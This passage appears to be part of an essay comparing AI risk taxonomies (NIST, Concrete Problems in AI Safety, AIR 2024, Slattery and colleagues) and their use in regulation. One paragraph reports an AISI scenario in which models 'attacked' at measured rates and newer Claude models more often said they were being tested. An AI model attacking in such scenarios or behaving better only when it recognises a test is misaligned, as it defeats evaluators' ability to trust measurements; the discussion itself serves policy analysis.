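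The other criticism of NIST's list is that it doesn't cover capable systems that pursue the wrong goal. GovAI and OpenAI made this point in 2022 when they asked NIST to add alignment. NIST could reply that validity already covers whether a system serves its intended purpose, and that a measurement agency shouldn't list a property nobody knows how to measure.

That position was reasonable in 2022, when most of the examples came from games, but it is weaker now. AISI replayed its scenario many times under different conditions and recorded how often each model attacked, which is the kind of measurement NIST might want. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so a low attack rate could mean that a model respects limits or only that it recognises a test.

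### A research agenda and a list of harms

Defenders of the early schemes can fairly say that critics expect too much of them. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set out to ask, in words that Raji and Dobbe quote, "what challenges remain to reducing accident risk" in machine learning. DeepMind offered its split as a way to organise research. A research plan can reasonably leave out some problems, as a plan for cancer research leaves out heart disease, without implying that those problems are harmless.

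This is a good defence of the researchers, but it doesn't help an official who uses their headings to decide what a company must check, because nobody is then responsible for a risk that has no heading. Raji and Dobbe's criticism is therefore better read as a warning about how people use the taxonomy than as a refutation of it.

*AIR 2024* describes many taxonomies as too short and says that those with fewer than 50 categories would benefit from more detail. Detail helps when two policies seem to agree on a broad heading but differ on what it covers. But a small hospital buying a diagnostic tool can't work through *AIR 2024*'s 314 categories, most of which have nothing to do with diagnosis. Slattery and colleagues suggest using their 24 kinds of risk as a checklist for design reviews, which is more manageable. They haven't yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

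A short list can also state what it leaves out, as CSET's overview did with operator training. A government framework could do the same for each subject it omits, and say who is supposed to deal with it.
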